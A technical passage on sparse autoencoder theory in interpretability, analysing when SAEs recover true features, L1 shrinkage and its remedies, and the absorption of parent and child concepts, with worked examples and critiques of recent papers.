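In the first example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), so x = (0.5, 0.2). The three scores are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The second feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes the first look like the strongest. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. Regression also gives (0.5, 0.2, 0), because every non-negative code that reproduces x has the form (0.5, 0.2 + t, t), and its L1 norm, 0.7 + 2t, is smallest at t =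 0. The true code has t = 0.8. A token whose true code was (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce the same activation vector, so no encoder could distinguish the two tokens.

In the second example, the scores are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so two of the three active features disappear from the SAE's code. Cui and colleagues call this feature vanishing. The codes that reproduce x have the form (0.4 + t, 0.2 + t, t). The true code has t = 0.3, but the L1 norm is again smallest at t = 0, so regression detects two features, one more than the SAE, and misses the third. Its code reproduces x exactly, while the SAE's squared error is a quarter of the squared length of x.

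The difference between (0.3, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) is an amortisation gap, which a better encoder would close. The rest of the error arises because three active features in two dimensions don't have a unique code. If only two of the three directions 120° apart were active, regression would recover them exactly. Regression can't recover an opposite pair whenever both features are active, because they cancel.

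### What extreme sparsity requires

These failures can occur only when at least two features are active. As S approaches 1, nearly every nonzero vector has only one active feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true dictionary gives the right code if no two features have a positive cosine. The active feature's score equals its strength, every other score is zero or negative, and ReLU sets the negative scores to zero.

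This regime is far from how language models are usually pictured. If there are many independent features, the average number active per token must be about 0.1 for 95% of the non-zero vectors to contain exactly one feature. About nine tokens in ten would then activate no feature.

The condition on cosines is also restrictive, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can avoid positive cosines with one another. The 768 dimensions of the small SAE would have room for at most 1,536 features, not 4,096. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test lies outside the theorem's conditions, because it used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. In that test, each latent responded to fewer features as the data became sparser, which fits the theory.

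Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose four features point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that no two have a positive cosine. An SAE that uses these directions rotated by 45° as both its encoder and its dictionary reconstructs every vector in the plane perfectly, because each latent and its opposite together reproduce the input's component along their shared line. Yet none of its atoms matches a feature. In their proof of uniqueness, Cui and colleagues work through only the case of two perpendicular features and extend the conclusion to all other cases.

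The same four latents are also a problem for the main theorem, which allows the SAE to have spare latents. When three features are 120° apart, the four latents reconstruct every vector fully, while the true dictionary with one unused latent loses part of every vector in which two features are equally active. The true dictionary is therefore not the minimum. The theorem's proof shows only that the reconstruction error averages to zero, which isn't enough to establish a minimum.

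In n dimensions, 2n latents arranged in opposite pairs along any set of perpendicular axes reconstruct every vector perfectly, however sparse the features are, with about n latents active on each input. Without an L1 penalty or a limit on active latents, an SAE's training loss is therefore no lower for the true dictionary than for such a solution. An L1 penalty can make it lower. For the four features in the plane, a single active feature of strength 1 has a code with an L1 norm of 1 in the true dictionary, but 1.41 in the rotated one, where two latents must be active to represent it.

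### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy based on the difference between the error in the code and the error in the reconstruction. If e is the error in the code, the squared reconstruction error is ‖D\*e‖², which differs from ‖e‖² by

eᵀ(D\*ᵀD\* − I)e.

In their first example, the error in the code is e = (0, 0.8, 0.8). The code's squared error is therefore 1.28, but the reconstruction error is zero because the two mistakes cancel. To narrow the gap between the two errors, they give less weight in the loss to coordinates of x where many features interfere. This weighting can't help in the first example, because a reconstruction error of zero remains zero under any weights.

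On the language model Pythia-160M, the weighted loss raised automatic interpretability scores in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. These scores are weak evidence that an SAE has recovered true features, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on a similar measure.

### Zero loss without recovery

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) covers sparse autoencoders whose encoder and dictionary have separate weights. It also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. The theory again assumes that features are independent and extremely sparse, and that the cosine between any two feature directions is at most a small number M.

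Tang and colleagues replace the loss by a sum over features, in which each term is the reconstruction error when that feature is active alone. With σ for the activation function, this approximate loss is zero exactly when

dⱼ = Dσ(Wdⱼ) for every true feature j.

The true dictionary nearly satisfies these equations, with a loss on the order of (1 − S)M². But many other dictionaries can satisfy them too, including the rotated one in the plane. Tang and colleagues give an example with four features in which the loss is close to zero but no learned direction matches a true one.

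Tang and colleagues also show how training can stall at a suboptimal solution. If we fix which latents fire for which features, the loss is convex in either the dictionary or the encoder when the other is held constant. A solution can therefore be the best for each part separately without being the best overall. They call this a partial minimum and prove that one exists for every achievable assignment of features to latents in which some latent responds to several features.

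Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. The loss is 1, and changing only the encoder or only the dictionary doesn't lower it. But this point lies on a plateau, because changing both together can gradually turn the mixed latent towards one of the features while the loss stays at 1. The other feature then has no latent, and the loss falls only if the dead latent starts to fire.

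This gives a reason for the common practice of resetting dead latents during training. Tang and colleagues found that resetting them after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss of a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. The lower loss shows that training escaped a poor solution, but not that the new latents matched true features.

### The Linear Representation Bench

To test their theory, Tang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench. It contains 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with cosines of at most 0.1 between them. Each feature is active with probability 0.01, so about ten are active in each of the 100,000 vectors. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if some encoder row's similarity to its direction meets a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.

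| SAE | Features recovered | Average best match | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 1,572 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 65 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 | 59 |

The ReLU SAE's failure fits the claim Tang and colleagues use it to support, that the loss has many solutions, but it is weak evidence against the L1 penalty. It activated 2,787 latents for about ten features, so whatever penalty it had was much too weak. Tang and colleagues don't report the penalty's strength. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct any vector in 768 dimensions without finding any features, since 1,536 latents in opposite pairs are enough. The ReLU SAE's average best match of 0.205 is also not far above the value of about 0.15 for 16,000 random rows.

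A well-chosen L1 penalty should work well on these data. Wainwright's average-case threshold implies that selecting ten active atoms from 1,000 known random ones takes about 150 dimensions, and the benchmark has 768. In Conjecture's planted test, a penalty that was too weak had also given good reconstruction but poor recovery. A fair test would raise the penalty until about ten latents were active, then measure recovery by comparing the decoder's atoms with the true directions. It would not use the encoder rows for this, because Garg and colleagues showed that an encoder row need not resemble its feature.

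The benchmark also lies outside the theory it was meant to test. The theory relies on vectors with exactly one active feature, and with 1,000 independent features the probability of such a vector is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0004.

That is 0.04%, or about 44 of the 100,000 vectors. More than 99.9% have at least two active features. The proof leaves out the number of features, so it bounds this share by (1 − S)², which would be 0.01% here. For the approximation to hold with 1,000 features, each would have to be active on far fewer than one vector in 1,000.

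The TopK SAE nevertheless recovered 82.2% of the features when about five were active on each vector, 84.9% with ten and 98.8% with 100. If recovery depended on vectors with a single feature, it would fall as the data became denser. The rise may be partly because features that appear more often give the SAE more examples to learn from. In a separate test, the TopK SAE recovered every feature when limited to 32 active latents, but 93.9% with a limit of 64 and 86.7% with a limit of 128.

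### Feature anchoring

The loss alone doesn't determine the dictionary, so Tang and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between some of the SAE's directions and directions the researcher already knows. This method, feature anchoring, raised the TopK SAE's recovery on the benchmark from 84.9% to 87.6%.

In a test that varied the number of features, Tang and colleagues report that 100 anchors raised a ReLU SAE's recovery from 0% to 100% with 800 features, but they give an average best match of 0.436 for the same run. These numbers can't both be right, because if every feature had a match above 0.9, the average would also have to be above 0.9.

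The experiment on real images used the average CLIP embedding of each ImageNet class as a known direction. With 30 anchors, a TopK SAE matched 24% of the class averages, up from none without anchors. This shows that an SAE can learn directions a researcher chooses, and more of them than were supplied, but not that CLIP uses those directions as features. Some class averages may also be so similar that a single atom matches several of them. Anchoring helps least with finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, which is where an unsupervised method is most needed.

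### A limit on co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once and limit how often any two of them coincide. Let F be the number of true features. For each ordered pair, take the tokens that contain the first feature and find the share that also contain the second. The largest of these shares, ρ, has to satisfy

ρ ≪ 1/√F.

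The theorem also assumes that each token has only a fixed number of active features, that these aren't too weak on average, and that different features have nearly perpendicular directions. Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the features are ε-identifiable. This means that any other dictionary that fits the data and meets the same conditions must contain a separate group of atoms for each true feature, and some weighted sum of that group has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with the feature. As the problem grows, ε shrinks towards zero.

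The definition allows a larger dictionary to split "France" into several atoms, as long as a combination of them points in the right direction. If the two dictionaries have the same size, the atoms must match one to one. Unlike most classical results, the theorem doesn't require knowing the number of features or assume anything about how the codes are distributed. But it doesn't rule out dictionaries that break the conditions, such as one whose latents often fire together.

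The proof constructs weighted combinations of the activation vectors that come close to the true features. A simple case is the average of the activation vectors for all tokens that contain the feature "France". That feature contributes to every vector, while any other feature contributes to only a small share of them, so the average points mostly towards "France". If "Europe" accompanied "France" on half of the tokens, the average would point partly towards "Europe" as well.

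Features of language easily exceed this limit. With 16,384 features, 1/√F is about 0.8%, so no other feature could be active on even 1% of the tokens where "Paris" is active. A child concept that always occurs with its parent, like "poodle" with "dog", has a co-occurrence of 1. Even independent features can exceed the limit if one of them is common. A feature active on 5% of all tokens is also active on 5% of the tokens where any independent feature is active, which exceeds the limit once there are more than 400 features.

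Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on synthetic data with 256 features, three active at a time, in 48 dimensions. Recovery fell sharply as they raised the co-occurrence ρ toward 1/√256, or about 6%. Below this limit, many latents had a cosine similarity close to 1 with some feature, and at the limit this group disappeared. This matches the predicted limit, but a test with a single number of features, F, can't show that the limit falls in proportion to 1/√F. The test also used Chen and colleagues' own training method, so SAEs trained in other ways may fail at a different point.

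### Training by firing rate

That method, bias adaptation, has no L1 penalty. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, while a separate rule sets each latent's offset. The rule lowers the offset of a latent that fires more often than its target rate and raises the offset of one that almost never fires. Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) divides the latents into about ten groups with different target rates, the highest being 10% of tokens, so that some latents suit common features and others suit rare ones.

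The method is based on an observation that Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, call neuron resonance. A latent learns a feature reliably only if its firing rate p falls within a band above the feature's own frequency f. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the band is

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, nf).

For a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 and a layer with 768 dimensions, the suitable firing rate for a latent ranges from 0.01% to 1%. A latent that fires too often responds to too many unrelated tokens, and their influence outweighs the feature's.

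Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version recovers every feature from a random start, in a fixed number of steps. They assume that the true directions are random, that all features are about equally common, and that the data satisfy the co-occurrence limit. In the simplified version, all latents share one fixed offset, and the SAE's output is scaled down almost to zero so that the latents don't affect one another. Each latent then moves towards the vectors that make it fire.

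The proof relies on some latents starting out well aligned with a feature by chance. If k features of equal strength are active on each token, each has strength 1/√k in a vector of fixed length, so a latent must start unusually well aligned with a given feature to fire because of it. The probability of this is about pᵏ, so with more than about F/pᵏ latents, every feature is likely to have at least one such latent. That latent fires on a much larger share of the tokens that contain its feature than of other tokens. Over all the tokens that make it fire, the contributions of other features largely cancel, so each training step turns the latent further towards its feature.

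The theorem requires an enormous number of latents unless k is very small. With 256 features, three active and a firing rate of 1%, the estimate is 256 million latents. With 4,096 features and 40 active, it is about 4 × 10⁸³. Far fewer are enough in practice. Chen and colleagues recovered the features in many of their synthetic tests with only a few latents per feature. They explain that in ordinary training, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the reconstruction error, so the other latents can learn something else. The theorem leaves out this interaction, so it doesn't explain why SAEs of normal size work.

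Chen and colleagues describe their theorem as the first recovery guarantee for training an SAE. Nguyen and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent on an autoencoder can recover non-negative sparse codes if it starts from suitable weights. The newer theorem guarantees recovery from random starting weights, but it requires a very wide SAE.

### GBA on planted and real activations

GBA has an advantage when the number of active features varies. Chen and colleagues planted 128 features in 42 dimensions, with three active in half of the vectors and 20 active in the other half. GBA recovered all 128, counting a cosine of at least 0.9 as a match. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% with a limit of 20 active latents, but only 24.2% with a limit of 30. GBA's recovery fell to 3.9% when its target rates were badly chosen, so it still depends on covering the right range of frequencies.

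Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same sparsity, GBA reconstructed the activation vectors about as well as TopK and better than an L1 SAE. The model's true features are unknown, so the researchers compared training runs with different random starts. In one layer, only 0.37% of GBA latents (about 240) had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. Runs that had all found the same true features would agree on far more of them, so the guarantee of recovering every feature doesn't carry over to this model. L1 SAEs were more consistent than GBA by most measures, although GBA did better among the few most strongly activated latents.

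On Gemma-2-2B, GBA explained 90% of the variance, compared with 82–87% for six other types of SAE, and scored best on four of nine measures in a standard benchmark. It came last, by a very small margin, at predicting concepts from a few latents.

### L1 training on correlated features

None of these theorems covers an ordinary SAE trained with an L1 penalty on correlated features. Cui and colleagues leave out the penalty and assume the features are independent. Tang and colleagues describe L1 training, but their theorems cover only the reconstruction error, and they list correlated concepts as a limitation. Chen and colleagues allow some correlation, but they replace the penalty with a rule for firing rates, and their limit on correlation excludes every parent-child pair of features.

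A theorem for L1 training would have to restrict how often features occur together, because the penalty can be lower for the wrong dictionary. In the earlier example of four features in the plane, some tokens might contain one feature and the rest two perpendicular ones, all of strength 1. The true dictionary then has an L1 norm of 1 on the first kind of token and 2 on the second. The dictionary turned by 45° has a norm of 1.41 on both, because it splits a single feature equally between two atoms and represents each pair with one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so once pairs make up more than about 41% of tokens, the average penalty is lower for the rotated dictionary.

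Even below that level, the theorem could guarantee only approximate recovery, with the learned atoms within some angle of the true ones. This is because the loss falls when an atom tilts slightly towards a feature that sometimes occurs with its own, as in the earlier example of "France" and "city". The earlier formula for that angle gives no bound when a child feature never occurs without its parent.

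## Shrunken activations in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty

An SAE with the right dictionary and the right support can still make every feature look weaker than it is. The L1 penalty causes this bias, which statisticians call shrinkage and SAE researchers often call feature suppression. Lowering an active latent slightly below its true value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

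### How much the penalty subtracts

Statisticians usually halve the squared error, which gives the loss

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A given λ in this loss has the same effect as 2λ in the loss used so far. If the atoms are perpendicular, the loss splits into a separate term for each atom. An atom whose dot product with x is s contributes ½(s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at

z = max(s − λ, 0).

This rule is called soft thresholding. At λ = 0.2, a true activation of 1.0 becomes 0.8, one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and one of 0.15 becomes 0. The strong feature loses a fifth of its activation and the moderate one loses two thirds, so shrinkage also distorts comparisons between features.

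When atoms overlap, how much each activation shrinks depends on which atoms are active together. If two active atoms have a cosine of c, the Lasso formula derived earlier shows that each activation shrinks by λ/(1 + c). At λ = 0.2, two features of strength 1 fall to 0.8 if their atoms are perpendicular, to 0.875 if the cosine is 0.6, and to 0.6 if it is −0.5. Activations shrink less when the atoms are similar because the resulting reconstruction errors add up, and more when the atoms are opposed because the errors partly cancel. In the small SAE from earlier sections, with 40 of 4,096 random atoms active, about two thirds of the active atoms' activations would shrink by between 0.8λ and 1.3λ.

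A ReLU encoder can carry out soft thresholding exactly when the atoms are perpendicular, by using an offset of −λ. If it can only rescale, so that a true activation z becomes az, the best factor is

a = 1 − λE[z]/E[z²],

where E denotes an average over tokens. For a feature whose strength is always g, the factor is 1 − λ/g. If the strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the factor at λ = 0.2 is 0.7. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, because tokens without it lower both averages in the same proportion.

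These results assume atoms of length 1, because longer atoms could make up for any shrinkage of the code. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative to fixing the length, which is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its atom. Atoms can then have any length, but the penalty still shrinks each latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

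### One λ for two jobs

The penalty must be strong enough to exclude false atoms but weak enough to leave the true activations nearly intact, and often no single λ does both. Zhang and Huang note that with perpendicular predictors, false selections rise sharply once λ falls below the noise level times √(2 ln m).

Suppose there are 768 perpendicular atoms, 40 of them active at strength 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each atom's dot product with x. Zhang and Huang's limit is then about 0.36. At that λ, only about one token in ten has a false active atom, but the true activations average 0.64 instead of 1. The λ that minimizes the squared error between the code and the true activations is about 0.11. At that value, the true activations average 0.89, but about 92 false atoms are active on each token.

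Fan and Lv say this conflict is why the Lasso tends to select many false variables in practice. Statisticians often choose λ for accurate prediction. This leads to a small λ, because the bias on large coefficients is about λ, and with a small λ the Lasso selects false variables.

### Remedies from regression

One remedy is a penalty that stops growing for large coefficients. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty rises at the same rate as the L1 penalty for coefficients up to λ, then more and more slowly, and is flat beyond aλ, where a is usually 3.7. So at λ = 0.2, it does not shrink activations above 0.74.

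The adaptive Lasso keeps the L1 penalty but gives each coefficient its own weight, typically one divided by a preliminary estimate of that coefficient, so large coefficients are penalized only slightly. Refitting is a simpler method that uses the Lasso to select the variables, then estimates their coefficients with an ordinary regression without a penalty. When the atoms are perpendicular, refitting is equivalent to hard thresholding, which leaves every score above the threshold unchanged.

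The table compares these methods for perpendicular atoms when each removes scores below 0.2. The adaptive Lasso uses the scores as its preliminary estimates.

| Score | Lasso | Adaptive Lasso | SCAD | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each remedy has a drawback. Refitting makes the estimate jump, since a tiny change in x that moves a score from 0.199 to 0.201 changes the estimate from 0 to 0.201. SCAD avoids jumps and leaves large coefficients unbiased, but it is not convex, so a solver may stop at a poor local minimum. In practice, solvers replace it with a series of weighted Lasso problems. Repeating the adaptive Lasso with updated weights keeps any coefficient that reaches zero at zero, because its weight becomes infinite.

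The result of refitting also depends on which atoms the Lasso selected. In the Lyon example, a moderate λ selects "France", "city" and the false atom "Paris". Refitting all three gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0, because no other combination of them reproduces x. If λ is so large that the Lasso selects only "Paris", refitting raises its strength to 1.2 and makes the mistake look more certain.

Another option is the thresholded Lasso, which Meinshausen and Yu showed can work even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the example with 92 false atoms, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove them all on nearly every token and keep the 40 true ones. Tardivel and Bogdan (2018), in *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, showed that if the true code has a smaller L1 norm than every other code that gives the same x, then for any fixed λ some cut-off recovers the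 right signs, and so the right support, once the true coefficients are large enough. Without that condition, no cut-off works, however large the coefficients are.

This condition is weaker than the irrepresentable one, and the difference can be large. In an example with 300 random predictors and 100 observations, Tardivel and Bogdan found that the Lasso could not recover the signs with more than 10 active variables, but the thresholded Lasso could with up to 25. With 20 active variables, the Lasso almost never succeeded, while the thresholded Lasso succeeded on about 95% of datasets once the coefficients were large. Tardivel and Bogdan chose the threshold by adding random decoy predictors and measuring how large the decoys' coefficients became.

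They also tested predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.9. When all the true coefficients were positive, as they are in an SAE, the irrepresentable condition was harder to meet than with mixed signs, but the weaker condition was easier to meet. A cut-off may therefore help more with an SAE's non-negative codes than the mixed-sign examples suggest. The theorem still requires strong features and an exact solver rather than a one-step encoder.

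### Feature suppression in Pythia-70M

In *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) looked for shrinkage in a real language model, Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 2,048 latents on each of its six layers, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions. For a single feature, their penalty implies that every activation shrinks by about 0.51. They measured shrinkage by dividing the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation vector and averaging the ratios.

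They then fine-tuned the trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty, updating only the decoder and a new scale factor for each latent. The encoder stayed frozen, so the same latents fired on the same tokens.

| Layer | Active latents | Length ratio before | Length ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.887 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.845 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
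| 5 | 50 | 0.868 | 0.929 |
| 6 | 81 | 0.995 | 1.001 |

Fine-tuning reduced the reconstruction error by about 9% on average. Putting an SAE's reconstructions into the language model raises its perplexity, and fine-tuning removed 24% of that increase. Most of the benefit came from correcting the activation strengths. With the atoms' directions fixed, fitting only the scale factors and a new decoder offset reduced the error by 6% and the perplexity increase by 16%. When Wright and Sharkey also let the encoder change, the codes became much less sparse.

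The length ratio overstates shrinkage because even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original if part of the original is missing. If x consists of one feature of strength 1 and an unexplained perpendicular part with a squared length of 0.25, an SAE that gives the feature its correct strength has a ratio of 0.89. The remaining gap in layers 2 to 5 may therefore reflect missing features rather than shrinkage.

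Wright and Sharkey also tested the prediction that every activation loses the same amount, whatever the feature's strength or frequency. They estimated each latent's loss from the correction that fine-tuning made to it. In layer 5, the increase in a latent's activation had almost no correlation with the logarithm of its strength (−0.08), which roughly fits the prediction. The increase had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the latent's frequency, which does not fit. The prediction assumes that the atoms are perpendicular. Real losses depend on which atoms are active together, and this may explain why frequent features lose more, but the experiment did not test it. Interference in the encoder can also lower activations, even without a penalty, and fine-tuning the decoder could not correct this.

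### Separating detection from strength

Gated SAEs address shrinkage during training. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into two paths, one that determines whether each latent is active and one that estimates its strength. The paths use the same encoder directions but have separate scales and offsets, which adds only two parameters per latent.

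The L1 penalty applies only to the path that decides which features are active. A yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive scores used to make it. An additional loss term trains those scores to reconstruct the input x through a frozen copy of the decoder. Otherwise, training could push them all towards zero without harming the reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the single factor, 1/γ, that makes an SAE's reconstructions most accurate when they are all multiplied by it. The reconstructions are unbiased when γ is 1 and too small when γ is below 1. Unlike the length ratio, γ is exactly 1 in the example with the unexplained perpendicular part. In a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for ordinary SAEs and fell further as the penalty grew, but stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs. The results were similar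 in Pythia-2.8B. Gated SAEs also used about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparably accurate reconstructions.

Correcting the strengths accounts for only a small part of this improvement. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength, shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to a Gated SAE remained. The rest of the improvement must come from better encoder or decoder directions.

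To compare the dictionaries alone, they replaced the encoders with an iterative solver. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels. Among ordinary SAEs, dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents reconstructed better than those trained with about 10, even when the solver could use only 10 atoms. A strong L1 penalty therefore seems to damage the dictionary as well as the code, and rescaling the activations can't repair the dictionary.

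### Thresholds and fixed counts

The threshold that a ReLU encoder uses to keep out interference also makes it underestimate strengths, because the encoder subtracts that threshold from every true activation. In the small SAE with tied weights, a threshold of 0.7 would turn a typical true score of 1 into 0.3. Larger encoder weights could restore the average strength, but they would also magnify the errors.

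JumpReLU SAEs avoid this subtraction by leaving scores above the threshold unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, the penalty is λ times L0, the number of active latents, so an activation of 10 adds the same penalty as an activation of 0.1. For perpendicular atoms and a halved squared error, activating a latent with score s reduces the error by s²/2 and increases the penalty by λ. The best rule is therefore hard thresholding at √(2λ).

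The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change to it usually has no effect on any one token, so the gradient is zero. Over many tokens, however, raising the threshold slightly switches off a few latents whose scores were just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one and changes the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate the net effect on the loss from scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The other parameters are trained only on the reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't push the activations towards zero.

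On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. This comparison did not measure shrinkage directly. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they never exceeded 0.06% of all latents.

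In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested TopK SAEs for shrinkage with a version of refitting. They fixed the decoder and the set of active latents on each token, then searched for the non-negative activations that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, refitting raised the activations on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, refitting did not tend to raise or lower them.

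Refitting still improved the TopK reconstructions noticeably, so individual activation strengths were wrong even without a systematic bias, as expected from a one-step encoder. Refitting the ReLU SAEs closed only part of their gap to TopK. This agrees with the experiment on frozen SAEs, which found that shrinkage explains only some of the damage.

Gao and colleagues also found a counterpart to the thresholded Lasso. At a similar number of active latents, training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applying a cut-off afterwards sometimes gave better reconstructions than training with a strong penalty. As with the Lasso, the weak penalty distorts the activations less, and the cut-off removes the extra latents.

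Recent work often uses these alternatives. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK SAE with 64 active latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o. For classification, it replaced the TopK rule with a shared threshold so that each latent's activation no longer depended on the others. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty on medical text. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) chose TopK to avoid shrinkage, arguing that it lets the model learn precise feature strengths. The refitting results support the claim that TopK removes the bias, but not the claim that the learned strengths are precise.

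### Errors that remain without the penalty

Removing the L1 penalty on strengths ends the systematic subtraction and the conflict over λ. It also removes the training incentive to tilt the "France" atom towards "city". Without the penalty, the tilt brings no benefit on tokens with both features and still causes an error on tokens with only "France". This holds when the codes are exact and the SAE can activate enough latents.

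Weak features can still disappear. A threshold of 0.2 removes a true activation of 0.15 even if it leaves larger activations unchanged, and a TopK SAE drops any feature that is not among the k strongest on a token.

Selection errors can also remain. In the Lyon example, a solver that tried every pair of atoms would choose "France" and "city", but a TopK encoder with tied weights and k = 2 would keep "Paris" and only one of the true atoms. Gated SAEs keep an L1 penalty on the path that decides which latents are active, so they can still make the Lasso's selection errors.

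Other failures come from parts of the training objective that every alternative to the L1 penalty keeps. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, to the reconstruction error. *A is for Absorption* attributes absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does, to optimising for sparsity. An L0 penalty or a limit on active latents also favours sparse codes, so the SAE can still activate fewer latents by using one that stands for both "poodle" and "dog" instead of two separate ones.

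## Parent and child concepts: composite features, splitting and absorption

When one concept never occurs without another, as "labrador" never occurs without "dog", a dictionary with the wrong atoms has a lower loss than the true one. This holds even if the true directions are perpendicular, the solver finds every code exactly and the data are unlimited.

### Dogs and labradors

Suppose the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular unit vectors, d and l. "Dog" is active alone on 10% of inputs, both features are active on 2%, and neither is active on the other 88%. An active feature always has strength 1. With the true atoms, the average L1 norm of the code is 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.14.

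Now suppose the composite atom c = (d + l)/√2 replaces the labrador atom. An input with both features equals √2·c, so a single latent with an activation of 1.41 reproduces it. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average L1 norm falls to 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 1.41 = 0.128.

| Dictionary | Average L1 | Average L0 | Inputs that activate the dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and labrador | 0.14 | 0.14 | All dogs |
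| Dog and composite | 0.128 | 0.12 | All dogs except labradors |

Penalising the number of active latents instead of their L1 norm doesn't help, because the composite lowers that number too. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct every input with the composite, but not with the true atoms.

The dog latent now fails to fire on one dog in six, although its atom points exactly along the true dog direction. The labrador latent fires on all labradors and nothing else, but its atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true labrador direction.

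Training can reach the composite in small steps. If the second atom makes an angle φ with d, the L1 norm on inputs with both features is 1 + tan(φ/2). This falls steadily from 2 at 90°, where the atom is l, to 1.41 at 45°, where it is the composite, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Below 45°, the dog latent's activation would have to be negative. *A is for Absorption* contains a similar proof, but in it the second atom grows longer as it takes on the dog direction. This exaggerates the reduction in the L1 norm, which ends at 0.12 instead of 0.128, but the conclusion also holds for atoms of length 1.

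An encoder with the rows d − l and √2·l computes the composite dictionary's codes exactly, with no offset, so the amortisation gap does not explain the composite features either.

The irrepresentable condition predicts the same failure. If the dictionary contains the composite and both true atoms, and the true atoms are active, the composite's value is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, above the limit of 1. The Lasso then selects the composite alone. More generally, if two active atoms have a cosine of a, an atom halfway between them has a value of √(2/(1 + a)), which exceeds 1 unless the two atoms are identical. A fixed dictionary would contain such an atom only by chance, like "Paris" in the Lyon example, but an SAE learns its dictionary, and creating such an atom can lower its training loss.

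### When the child can occur alone

Few concepts in text are perfectly nested. The labrador feature might also fire without "dog", for example in texts about the Canadian region of Labrador. The composite dictionary reconstructs such an input badly, with a squared error of 0.5, so the best atom lies between l and the composite. The table gives this atom for the loss ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ with λ = 0.2, assuming exact codes and a fixed dog atom.

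| Labrador inputs without "dog" | Tilt of the labrador atom towards "dog" | Dog latent's activation when both features are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45° | 0 |
| 10% | 44° | 0 |
| 20% | 19° | 0.57 |
| 50% | 5° | 0.82 |

Without any tilt, shrinkage would leave the dog latent at 0.90. Even if one in ten labrador inputs lacks the dog feature, the dog latent still does not activate on any labrador input that has it.

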